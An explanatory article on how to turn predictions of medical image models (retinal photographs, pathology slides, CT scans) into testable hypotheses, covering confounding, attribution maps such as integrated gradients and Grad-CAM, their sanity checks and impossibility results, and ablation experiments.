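# From AI Predictions to Testable Hypotheses: Explaining Signals That Experts Cannot See in Medical Images

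## What can a model trained on outcomes see that experts cannot?

Many machine learning models for medical images, such as X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the eye, learn to give the same grades that doctors gave. Others learn to predict facts that doctors do not read from the image, such as the patient's sex, the result of a gene test, or a cancer found a year later. Some of these models predict well, but at first nobody knows what in the image their predictions depend on.

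The two most important kinds of image in this field are fundus photographs and stained tissue slides. A fundus photograph is a colour picture of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil. It shows the retina, its blood vessels and the optic disc, which is the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. An eye doctor might check one for the small bleeds that diabetes causes. A stained tissue slide holds a very thin slice of tissue, usually coloured with the dyes hematoxylin and eosin, which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most of the rest pink. A pathologist looks at it under a microscope to decide, for example, whether a growth from the colon is cancer.

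A classifier is a model that sorts images into classes, usually by giving each image a score. If a smoking classifier gives one fundus photograph 0.8 and another 0.3, it ranks the first patient as more likely to smoke.

### Readings and records

A classifier starts with random settings. For each training image, a program compares the classifier's answer with the recorded answer, called the label, and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the error. What the classifier can learn therefore depends on where the labels came from.

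Suppose doctors grade 100 photographs of eyes with early disease and mark 30 of them healthy because the signs are too faint. Training a classifier on those grades rewards it for repeating the 30 mistakes. Such labels can still produce very good models. The review *Retinal Vasculature as a Non-Invasive Window for Preeclampsia Prediction and Assessment* reports that networks trained on large labelled collections detect diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that diabetes causes, as well as experts do. A model trained on the pooled grades of many doctors may even grade more consistently than any one of them. But it cannot learn a sign that played no part in anyone's grading.

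Labels from a registry, a blood test or a gene sequencer don't depend on what anyone can see in the image. During training, any pattern in the image that correlates with the label can help reduce the model's error, whether or not the pattern has a name. The model can therefore find signals that experts miss, but it can also make correct predictions from traces of the camera, the hospital or the patient's history rather than from signs of disease. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) predicted the disease labels of chest X-rays from discharge summaries of earlier hospital stays, without using the X-rays. The words "clavicle" and "rib" in an earlier summary helped predict the label "fracture" on a later image. Image models performed substantially worse when tested on a matched population.

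### Sex, smoking and blood pressure from a photograph of the eye

The best-known outcome-trained models came from Google. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained them on images from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2018). The images came from UK Biobank, a British study of 500,000 volunteers, and EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease (preprint, *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). The labels included age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, body mass index and HbA1c, a measure of long-run blood sugar.

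The team tested the models on held-out data from 12,026 other patients in UK Biobank and 999 in EyePACS. Held-out data matter because a network with 22 million adjustable numbers, like this one, can fit quirks of its training images that no new patient shares. An explanation also needs to be tested on images that the researcher didn't use to come up with it. If a researcher browses 50 photographs and suspects that men's vessels run straighter, those 50 cannot test the idea, even if the classifier never trained on them, because the researcher shaped the idea to fit them.

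The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no labels is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". For smoking, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen smoker a higher score than a randomly chosen non-smoker. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The model of Poplin and colleagues reached 0.71. *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision* (Peng, 2018) describes this to lay readers as telling a smoker's retina from a non-smoker's 71% of the time. That is correct for such pairs, but it gives little indication of how reliably the model would classify a single patient.

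Poplin and colleagues' model predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97 in both test groups, although one group was mostly white and fairly healthy and the other mostly Hispanic and diabetic. Sex is not a health outcome, but it is a useful test case because the label is almost always right and retina specialists knew of no sign that would let them predict it. Poplin and colleagues did not test ophthalmologists, so the claim that experts cannot do this rests on what the profession knew about retinas, not on a measured score. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes earlier work in which features that people measure in the photograph, such as vessel angles and the shape of the optic disc, gave an AUC of about 0.78 in young adults. The figure of 0.97 also does not hold everywhere, since Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of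 patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached 0.80 from fundus images in a mixed clinical population.

The other predictions varied widely in accuracy. Age predictions for UK Biobank patients were off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years if the group's mean age were guessed for everyone. For systolic blood pressure, the average error was 11.35 mmHg, compared with 14.57 mmHg for guessing the mean. The improvement for body mass index was small (3.29 against 3.62), and for HbA1c the model explained only 9% of the variation between patients.

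Poplin and colleagues also trained a model to predict directly whether a patient would have a major cardiac event within five years of the photograph. Its AUC was 0.70, based on only 105 events in the test group. Age alone scored 0.66. Age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and body mass index together scored 0.72, and adding the photograph raised that to 0.73, a difference well within the margin of error. So the photograph held information about the heart that nobody had known how to read from it, but those five risk factors seem to provide most of the same information.

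### Image models in 2025 and 2026

More recent models predict things that would change a patient's treatment. Lung adenocarcinoma is the most common form of lung cancer, and patients whose tumours carry a mutation in a gene called EGFR need different drugs. Molecular tests for the mutation use up scarce tissue, and full sequencing takes two to three weeks. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes EAGLE, a model trained on 5,174 slides from one New York cancer centre to predict the mutation from the ordinary stained slide. EAGLE scored an AUC of 0.847 on further slides from that centre, 0.870 on slides from elsewhere, and 0.890 in a silent trial, where it ran on new patients' slides while their care went on as usual.

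Rakaee, Nassar and colleagues (2026) then tested EAGLE independently in *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*. They found an AUC of 0.83 in 1,759 patients in Boston and 0.81 in 339 patients in Europe, which is a good result for an independent test. Among the Asian patients in Boston, the AUC fell to 0.68. That subgroup was small and the margin of error wide (0.55 to 0.78), but the team could not attribute the drop to the mutation being more common in these patients. They suspect that the tumors look different in ways the training slides did not cover. Until someone can name the features EAGLE depends on, it is hard to check this explanation or to predict where the model will fail next.

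*Next-generation AI for visually occult pancreatic cancer detection in a low-prevalence setting*, a 2026 paper in *Gut* by Ajit Goenka of Mayo Clinic and his colleagues, describes REDMOD, a model trained on CT scans of people who were later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. According to Mayo Clinic, radiologists had originally read all of the scans as normal. On 493 held-out patients, 63 of whom later developed the cancer, REDMOD scored an AUC of 0.82. It flagged 73.0% of the future cancers, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Radiologists who looked at the scans again caught 38.9%, so the disease was hard to see on these scans but not strictly invisible.

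Any reader can catch more cancers by flagging more scans, so the 73.0% has to be judged alongside the false alarms. In a separate group of 539 people without the cancer, REDMOD correctly cleared 81.3%. If 1 in 100 people scanned had a hidden tumor, then among 10,000 people the model would flag 73 of the 100 cancers and about 1,850 healthy people, so roughly one flag in 26 would be right. Some of the signal could also reflect age, if the texture of the pancreas changes as people get older. BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, describes the two groups as matched by age, yet gives their average ages as 69 for the future patients and 64 for the others. Mayo Clinic has begun a prospective study in patients at elevated risk, which should be more informative than another retrospective test.

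Studies that track later outcomes often report a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which an event occurs in two groups. If 2 in every 1,000 women in one group develop breast cancer each year and 4 in every 1,000 in another, the hazard ratio is 2. HealthDay's *RSNA* (2025), a news report from the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, describes a model that estimates five-year breast cancer risk from the mammogram alone. Women the model rated high risk developed cancer at 4.49 times the rate of those it rated average risk. For breast density, which radiologists do read from the image, the hazard ratio was 1.16. Constance Lehman, who led the work, said that the model detects changes "that the human eye can't see". The comparison with density doesn't establish this, because density is only one coarse reading and radiologists might see more if they were looking for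 risk.

### Three claims that an explanation can make

Suppose someone says the smoking classifier relies on the width of the retinal vessels. This could be a claim about the model, that its output depends on vessel width, so widening the vessels in a photograph raises the smoking score. It could be a claim about the population, that smokers have wider vessels than non-smokers, regardless of what any classifier does. Or it could be a claim about the cause, for instance that smoking widens the vessels. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

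A model can use wide vessels as a sign of smoking even if smokers in the population don't have wider vessels. Suppose a hospital photographs most of its smokers in the lung clinic, where an old camera blurs edges and makes every vessel look a tenth wider, and most of its non-smokers in the eye clinic, where the camera is sharper. A classifier trained on these images learns to associate wide vessels with smoking, and its score rises when someone widens the vessels in an image. But when a researcher photographs 500 smokers and 500 non-smokers with a single camera, the vessels average 150 micrometres in both groups. Testing the classifier on held-out patients from the same hospital would not have revealed the problem, because they were photographed in the same two clinics.

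Suppose that smokers in an invented town have wider vessels than non-smokers, averaging 156 micrometres against 152, but that smoking has no effect on vessel width. Heavy drinking widens vessels from 150 to 160 micrometres and also makes people more likely to smoke. In this town, 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers drink heavily, which is enough to produce the two averages. Among heavy drinkers, smokers and non-smokers have the same vessel width, and the same is true among everyone else. Drinking is a confounder, which means that it influences both the feature (vessel width) and the outcome (smoking), so the two are associated although neither causes the other. The claim about the population is true here, and a doctor could use vessel width as a weak hint of smoking, but the claim that smoking widens vessels is false. A patient who gave up smoking but kept drinking heavily would see no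 change in their vessels.

Models trained on eye photographs can pick up both known signs of a condition and associations produced by confounding. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) lists widened retinal veins as a known sign behind predictions of smoking. It also reports that, in photographs of the front of the eye, thicker eyeliner was associated with lower hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Sex is the likely confounder, because women wear more make-up and tend to have lower hemoglobin.

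To support a claim that a model uses a feature, a researcher has to change that feature in the image, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. Researchers often rely on less direct evidence. Poplin and colleagues, for example, drew attribution maps, which mark how much each part of an image contributed to the output, but a map that highlights a vessel doesn't show whether its width, colour or course matters. The *Gut* paper on REDMOD reports that texture measurements predicted better when made after a mathematical filter was applied than without it (AUC 0.82 against 0.74), which is evidence about what the model uses. The paper also suggests that the filtered measurements capture disrupted tissue architecture, but this is a claim about the patient's pancreas, and testing it would require tissue.

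A claim about the population can be tested without a classifier. Researchers have to define the feature precisely enough that two people measuring the same photograph get nearly the same number. They then measure it in held-out patients without knowing who has the outcome, preferably with other cameras and in other hospitals, and compare patients with and without the outcome. If a large enough sample shows no difference, the claim is doubtful, even if the classifier responds strongly to the feature.

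Claims about the cause are the hardest to support. Comparing similar people, as with the heavy drinkers, accounts only for confounders that were recorded. Researchers can go further by following people over time to see whether their vessels narrow after they stop smoking, or by offering help with quitting to a random half of a group and comparing vessels a year later. Lang and Cole-Lewis state that their image-based method does not establish causality, and Peng listed the effects of lifestyle changes and medication on the retinal predictions as future work. No such trial is possible for sex. An explanation of why men's and women's retinas differ would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the difference is present in young children or appears at puberty.

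## What does an attribution map show?

Attribution maps usually use colours laid over the original image to show how much each region contributed to the classifier's output. Many papers call them saliency maps or heat maps. Researchers compute them in many ways, and two methods can produce quite different maps for the same image and classifier, so what a map means depends on the method used.

### How to compute a map

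A computer stores a fundus photograph as a list of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. A trained classifier is a formula that turns this list into a score, S. The simplest map, the plain gradient, records how fast S changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. For pixel i, with brightness xᵢ, this is ∂S/∂xᵢ. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.002, the gradient there is 0.2. Software calculates the gradient for every pixel in a single backward pass through the network. Researchers often colour the map by the size of the gradient and drop its sign, so a reader can't tell whether a brighter pixel would raise or lower the score.

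The gradient measures only the effect of small changes. Suppose a classifier's score rises as the optic disc gets paler, then levels off at 0.99. In a photograph with a very pale disc, making the disc slightly paler or darker barely changes the score, so the gradient there is close to zero even though the pale disc produced the score.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this problem by starting from a baseline, often a completely black image. The software brightens the black image in small steps until it becomes the photograph, computes the gradient at every step and averages the results. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's brightness in the photograph and in the baseline. With b for the baseline and t for the fraction of the way from baseline to photograph, the value for pixel i is:

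IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact value. The attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's score. If the photograph scores 0.9 and the baseline, a black image, scores 0.5, the map divides 0.4 among the pixels.

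The same paper describes the choice of baseline as an open research question, and the choice affects the result. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph always gets a value of zero, however much the classifier depends on it, because its brightness doesn't differ from the baseline. Retinal vessels are darker than the tissue around them, so a black baseline tends to reduce their share of the attribution.

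*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method that works on one of the network's inner layers instead of on the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each layer holds a stack of small grids called channels, and a channel has high values wherever the image contains a certain pattern, such as a curved edge. Grad-CAM takes the last of these layers and gives each channel k a weight:

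αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Here Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of channel k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The weight is the average rate at which the score rises when the channel's values rise. The map is the weighted sum of the channels, and the function ReLU sets every negative result to zero:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose there are only two channels, with weights of 0.3 and −0.1. In the cell covering the optic disc, the channels have values of 5 and 0, so the sum is 0.3 × 5 − 0.1 × 0 = 1.5. In a cell covering a large vessel, the values are 1 and 4, so the sum is 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = −0.1, which ReLU turns into zero. The map marks the disc and leaves the vessel blank, although the vessel lowered the score. If the score is for "female", blank areas can therefore contain evidence for "male".

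Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. One cell of an 8 by 8 grid covers about as much of a fundus photograph as the optic disc does. Guided Grad-CAM, which Delavari and colleagues later used to study sex differences in the retina, produces a sharper map. It multiplies the coarse map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a modified gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network.

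### What a marked optic disc can mean

Poplin and colleagues printed one photograph of a woman's retina with a separate green overlay for each prediction. Suppose the overlay for sex covers her optic disc. The disc has a diameter, a colour, a rim that is more or less sharp, and large vessels that leave it at certain angles. A classifier that relied on any one of these properties could produce the same overlay. Enlarging the disc in the image without changing its colour would change the score of a classifier that relied on size, but not of one that relied on colour. The reader can't tell from the overlay which result to expect.

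A very fine map can sometimes help narrow down which property of the optic disc a classifier uses. A classifier that measures the disc's diameter should respond mostly to pixels at the rim, while one that measures its colour should respond to the whole surface. But a classifier that measures the sharpness of the rim, or the vessels that cross it, should also respond to pixels at the rim. Other properties, such as the distance between the disc and the centre of the retina, have no location of their own. If the classifier used that distance, a map might mark the disc, the centre, both or neither.

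Poplin and colleagues made their maps with soft attention. The network learns how much weight to give each region while it learns to predict, and the map displays the weights. They trained a separate network for each prediction, and these networks were smaller and less powerful than the ones that produced the published accuracies. The maps for sex therefore come from a different network than the one with an AUC of 0.97, and they explain that network's predictions only if both networks learned to use the same features.

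Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 maps for each prediction and marked which features each map highlighted, without knowing what the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage of maps for which they agreed that the map highlighted a given feature.

| Prediction | Vessels | Optic disc | Non-specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Smoking | 91% | 25% | 38% |
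| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| HbA1c | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| Body mass index | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The disc stood out in 78% of the maps for sex but in at most 33% of the maps for anything else, which suggests that it mattered more to the network for sex than for the other predictions. The disc is the brightest object in most fundus photographs, but brightness alone would not explain this difference. At least 49 of the 100 maps for sex must have highlighted both the disc and the vessels, because the two percentages add up to 149. The large vessels run through the disc, so these maps don't separate the two.

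A clear map also doesn't mean that the signal is strong. The predictions of HbA1c were weak, but their maps highlighted vessels 78% of the time. The model for diastolic blood pressure explained 32% of the variation between patients, more than three times as much as for HbA1c, but nearly all its maps were non-specific.

The maps for sex imply one testable hypothesis about the model, which is that covering the disc should reduce the classifier's accuracy more than covering another patch of the same size. They imply only that something about the disc or the vessels differs between men and women in the population. This is too vague to test, because a researcher who measures enough properties of any organ will probably find some difference. "Women have smaller discs than men" would be specific enough, but the maps support it no better than "women have redder discs".

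### Does the map depend on the classifier?

A map can only explain a classifier if it would look different for a different classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the map after each step. One of their networks was Inception v3, the design Poplin and colleagues used for their main predictions, here trained to recognise everyday objects. After the last step, none of the learned settings remained, so a map that still looked the same could not have reflected anything the network had learned.

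In their other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, although it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. With CT scans, this would mean assigning the diagnoses at random. If the maps stay the same, they don't explain anything about the relation between a scan and its diagnosis.

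The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in an image without using a classifier. Outlines often coincide with the things a person expects to matter, so a viewer can easily mistake them for an explanation.

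After several blocks of layers had been randomized, the integrated gradients map still showed the shape of a bird, but its pattern of positive and negative values had no relation to the original. The bird remained visible because the method multiplies by the input, and multiplying random numbers by a picture of a bird still gives something that looks like a bird. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) left out that multiplication, the maps did change when the settings were randomized.

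These experiments used convolutional networks and smaller, simpler networks, but many recent image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation test to a transformer whose design lets researchers trace its score to individual patches. Randomising the transformer's settings changed the maps greatly, so they passed. Passing shows only that a map depends on the classifier in some way, so a map can pass and still mark the wrong place.

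### Maps compared with radiologists' outlines

Several teams have tested whether maps mark the right place by using diseases that radiologists can outline. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) tested eight kinds of map on chest X-rays with pneumonia or with pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall). It scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well its brightest pixels covered the outlined area and nothing else. For pneumothorax, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained specifically to draw outlines scored 0.404.

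They also averaged all the outlines from the training and validation images into one picture and used it as the "map" for every patient. This picture contains no information about the patient or the classifier, yet it scored 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.465 for pneumonia. For both diseases, XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, was the only one of the eight methods that beat it. But XRAI failed the team's version of the randomisation test, and none of the methods met all of the team's criteria.

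Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test in the study by Arun and colleagues, although both had failed it in the work of Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues used a numerical threshold, under which a method passed if randomising the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. The two results show that whether a method passes depends on the threshold as well as on the images, so they don't necessarily conflict.

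Another of their tests matters more for forming hypotheses from maps. They trained the same type of network twice from different random starting points and compared the two maps for each X-ray, on a scale where 1 means identical. For pneumothorax, the eight methods scored between 0.176 and 0.643, while two separately trained outlining networks scored 0.976. Retraining a classifier might therefore lead a researcher who studies its maps to a different hypothesis.

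Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven kinds of map with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same X-rays so that the team could measure how closely one expert matches another. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its overlap with the reference was on average about a quarter lower than the second group's (26.6% in the preprint, 24.0% in the published version). It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. On two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), it overlapped with the reference more than the second group's outlines did.

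The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, but the strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map may have been wrong, or it may have correctly shown that the classifier recognised these X-rays by something else that patients with tubes have in common, such as lying in bed. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that comparing maps with outlines can't distinguish a poor map from a classifier that relies on other parts of the image.

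Tests on three-dimensional scans have found similar problems. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 marked the correct slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper reports better results for its own model, a transformer built on the foundation model DINOv2, which had already learned general visual patterns from a large collection of images. This is encouraging, but the ratings come from one radiologist, in a study by the model's developers.

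### What mathematics rules out

Better software might fix some of these failures, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that applies to any complete and linear method, however well it is implemented. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, when the classifier adds up separate contributions from each feature, the value for a feature depends only on that feature's contribution. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

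A classifier whose only input is the brightness of the disc illustrates the problem. Suppose the brightness is 0.6 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline, and the score is 0.7 for the photograph and 0.5 for the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is 0.2. But at a brightness of 0.6, the score could be rising, falling after a peak at 0.4, or flat. The attribution is 0.2 in all three cases, so it doesn't show how the score would change if the disc were slightly brighter. Linearity extends the argument to images with many pixels.

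The theorem rests on two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about. Second, the family of possible classifiers includes some that behave in each of the two ways the user wants to tell apart, and their outputs can vary freely further from the image. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better results across the whole family than guessing would. For example, if a rule detects 70% of the classifiers that depend on a pixel, it can't guarantee to recognize more than 30% of those that don't.

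This is a worst-case result, and real training might produce only well-behaved classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten networks for each of three standard sets of small images. They tested how well attributions predicted whether brightening a pixel would raise the score, and whether the score was sensitive to that pixel at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance. The plain gradient also performed close to chance on images, but it did better on some tabular datasets.

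The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which reliably shows the effect of a small enough change, or Grad-CAM, whose values don't add up in the required way. It also doesn't rule out finding the answer by changing the feature many times and recording the score. In one example with ten pixels, about 20,000 runs of the classifier were enough to detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided the score cannot change too abruptly.

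*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, proves that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair in order. If people with larger discs also tended to have wider vessels, one network might rely on the disc and another on the vessels, with the same accuracy. A ranking faithful to each network would have to change from one to the other. It would be unwise to conclude that the disc matters more from Poplin and colleagues' table, in which 78% of maps highlight the disc and 71% the vessels.

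### When the model may know more than the expert

Comparing maps with experts' outlines makes sense for pneumothorax, because a radiologist can see where the air is. But many evaluations use agreement with people as a general standard. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for maps, scores them partly on how well they align a model's reasoning with human reasoning. For a model trained on outcomes, this standard can give the wrong map a high score. No ophthalmologist could outline the part of a retina that reveals a person's sex. In the scans that REDMOD flagged long before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, the radiologists had originally seen nothing to outline.

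Suppose a classifier predicts heart attacks from a faint texture at the edge of the retina that nobody has described. A correct map would mark the edge, but experts who expected vessels would rate it as poor. They would give a good rating to a map that merely traced outlines, because it would mark the vessels. So disagreement with experts can mean that the map is wrong, that the classifier uses an artefact, or that the classifier has found something new, and the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is ambiguous too, as Arun and colleagues' test showed with a fixed average picture.

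Even for glaucoma, which doctors diagnose partly from the optic disc, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* found little agreement between maps of the disc's sectors and medical criteria. The agreement it did find disappeared on other data.

Judging maps by the classifier's behaviour avoids relying on experts but has its own difficulties. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* revealed chest X-rays to a classifier bit by bit, starting with the parts that each map marked most strongly, and measured how quickly the prediction recovered. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 of a random mask, although its maps had looked more focused. The paper advises caution about the measure because it contradicted the visual impression, but the reliability of that impression is itself in doubt.

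A researcher can get around both problems by planting a signal. For example, they could brighten a corner of every woman's photograph by an amount too small to notice, train a classifier for sex on these images, and confirm that it fails when the brightening is removed. The researcher then knows that the classifier relies on the corner, even though no expert could see the change, so a good map should mark that corner. A map that passes this test might still fail on a texture spread over the whole retina.

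### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution maps can accept most of this criticism and reply that a map only has to suggest a hypothesis, which other methods can then test. Researchers don't have to prove that a source of hypotheses is reliable before using it. Poplin and colleagues presented their own maps as a starting point for further research into where the associations come from. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* likewise acknowledges that integrated gradients doesn't address how features interact or what logic the network follows.

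The reply is fair, but a map should then lead to better hypotheses than a researcher would have had without it. For predicting sex from retinal photographs, the gain seems modest. A fundus photograph has few landmarks, and an ophthalmologist would probably have started with the optic disc and the vessels anyway. The maps gave a reason to look at the disc first, but they didn't indicate what to measure there.

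Maps are more useful when the location alone is suspicious. If a map for a pneumonia classifier marks the hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, something may be wrong, whether the classifier responds to the shape of the letters or their brightness. *Grad-CAM* also reports that its maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. A label that the map leaves unmarked may still affect the prediction, because a classifier can depend on a pixel to which integrated gradients gives a value of zero. In either case, the researcher can cover the label and see if the predictions change.

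## What does removing part of an image prove?

If a classifier relies on the optic disc, covering the disc should make its predictions worse. In this kind of test, called ablation, researchers remove something from the image and measure how much the classifier's output changes for that image, or how much its accuracy falls over many images. They can remove a region by covering it, colour by turning the photograph grey, or fine detail by blurring the photograph.

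### Hiding a region and retraining without it

Hiding the disc from an existing classifier tests whether that classifier depends on it. Training a new classifier on photographs with the disc covered tests whether the rest of the photograph contains enough information to predict sex. The new classifier may use features that the old one ignored, so its accuracy doesn't show what the old one relied on.

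Suppose a test group has 100 women and 100 men. A faint sign appears in the optic disc of 90 of the women and 10 of the men, and the same 100 people have a matching sign in their vessels. A classifier that answers "woman" whenever the sign is present is right about 90 women and 90 men, so its accuracy is 90%. It could reach that accuracy by using only the disc, by accepting the sign in either place, or by requiring it in both. The table gives the accuracy in each case, assuming that the classifier treats a covered region as one without the sign.

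| Classifier | Nothing covered | Disc covered | Vessels covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the disc | 90% | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Accepts the sign in either place | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Requires the sign in both places | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Retrained on what remains visible | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

If the classifier can use the sign in either place, covering one region doesn't lower its accuracy, but covering both reduces it to guessing. A researcher who covered one region at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. Retraining can mislead in a similar way. The classifier that uses only the disc drops to 50% without it, but a new classifier trained on images without the disc learns to use the vessels and reaches the original 90%.

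Researchers can detect such redundancy by covering several regions at once, or by showing one region alone. Here, a classifier trained on the disc alone and another trained on the vessels alone would each reach 90%. The computation needed to test every combination grows quickly, though. Nine regions can be covered or left visible in 512 combinations, and the retraining test requires a new network for each.

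### Unfamiliar images

Covering part of an image produces a picture unlike anything in the training data. A black circle in place of the optic disc might resemble a large bleed, and the score could change for that reason even if the classifier had never used the disc.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They tested a network that correctly classified 76.68% of unaltered test images from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. So lost information explains only about 13 of the 76 percentage points, and the rest of the drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images. The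 surviving pixels were scattered over the whole picture, so the result doesn't show that a network can do without any particular region.

The same team ran an experiment on artificial data. Each example consisted of 16 numbers that shared the same random noise, and only four carried information about the label. The team removed the 12 uninformative numbers first. A linear model trained on all 16 quickly lost accuracy, because it had used those 12 to cancel out the noise. Retrained models lost no accuracy until the team started to remove the informative numbers. The drop without retraining correctly showed what the original model depended on, but it would have misled anyone trying to find which numbers carried information about the label.

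Hooker and colleagues tested attribution maps by removing the pixels that each map ranked highest, retraining the network and checking whether accuracy fell further than after random removal. It did not for the plain gradient, integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias linked to blurriness.

Retraining can also mislead when the covering itself carries information. If a black patch follows the outline of each patient's optic disc, a new classifier can still learn the disc's size from the patch's size. A patch of fixed size avoids this problem.

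### Ablation in photographs of the eye

Diabetic macular edema is a swelling of the macula, the center of the retina. Doctors diagnose it with optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina, because a flat photograph doesn't show thickness directly. Varadarajan, Bavishi and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema grades from fundus photographs*, trained a classifier on 6,039 photographs from a hospital in Bangkok, using labels from the scans. On 1,033 other photographs, its AUC was 0.89. It correctly ruled out swelling in 80% of the eyes without it. Three retina specialists detected about the same share of the swollen eyes as the classifier, but correctly ruled out swelling in only 45% to 50% of the eyes without it.

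To locate the signal, eye specialists marked the optic disc and the fovea, the centre of the macula, in every photograph. The team then trained separate networks on images that showed only a circle around one of these landmarks, with the rest blacked out. A circle around the fovea with a radius of a quarter of the optic disc's diameter was enough for an AUC of 0.75. A radius of one disc diameter gave more than 0.85, close to the result for the whole photograph. Circles around the optic disc needed a radius of 2.5 disc diameters before the AUC exceeded 0.8. A circle that large extends roughly as far as the fovea, so even this result may depend on the macula.

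Each network was given only one region, so a second copy of the signal elsewhere could not mask the first. The result also makes anatomical sense, since the label was retinal thickness at the fovea. It shows where the information is, but the original classifier could have used other parts of the photograph as well. It also doesn't show what in the macula indicates the swelling. Screening programmes look for hard exudates, small deposits near the fovea, but the specialists could see those too and did much worse.

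Anemia, a shortage of hemoglobin, is harder to locate because the label comes from a blood test and isn't tied to any part of the retina. In *Detecting Anemia from Retinal Fundus Images* (2019), Mitani, Liu and colleagues predicted it from UK Biobank photographs with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for a model that used only facts such as age, sex and blood pressure. They applied four kinds of mask during both training and testing, and averaged three networks for each. When they masked the top and bottom of the photographs, the AUC began to fall only after about 80% of the image was covered. It began to fall at about 20% when they masked a horizontal stripe through the middle, and at about 40% when they masked a central circle or the outer rim.

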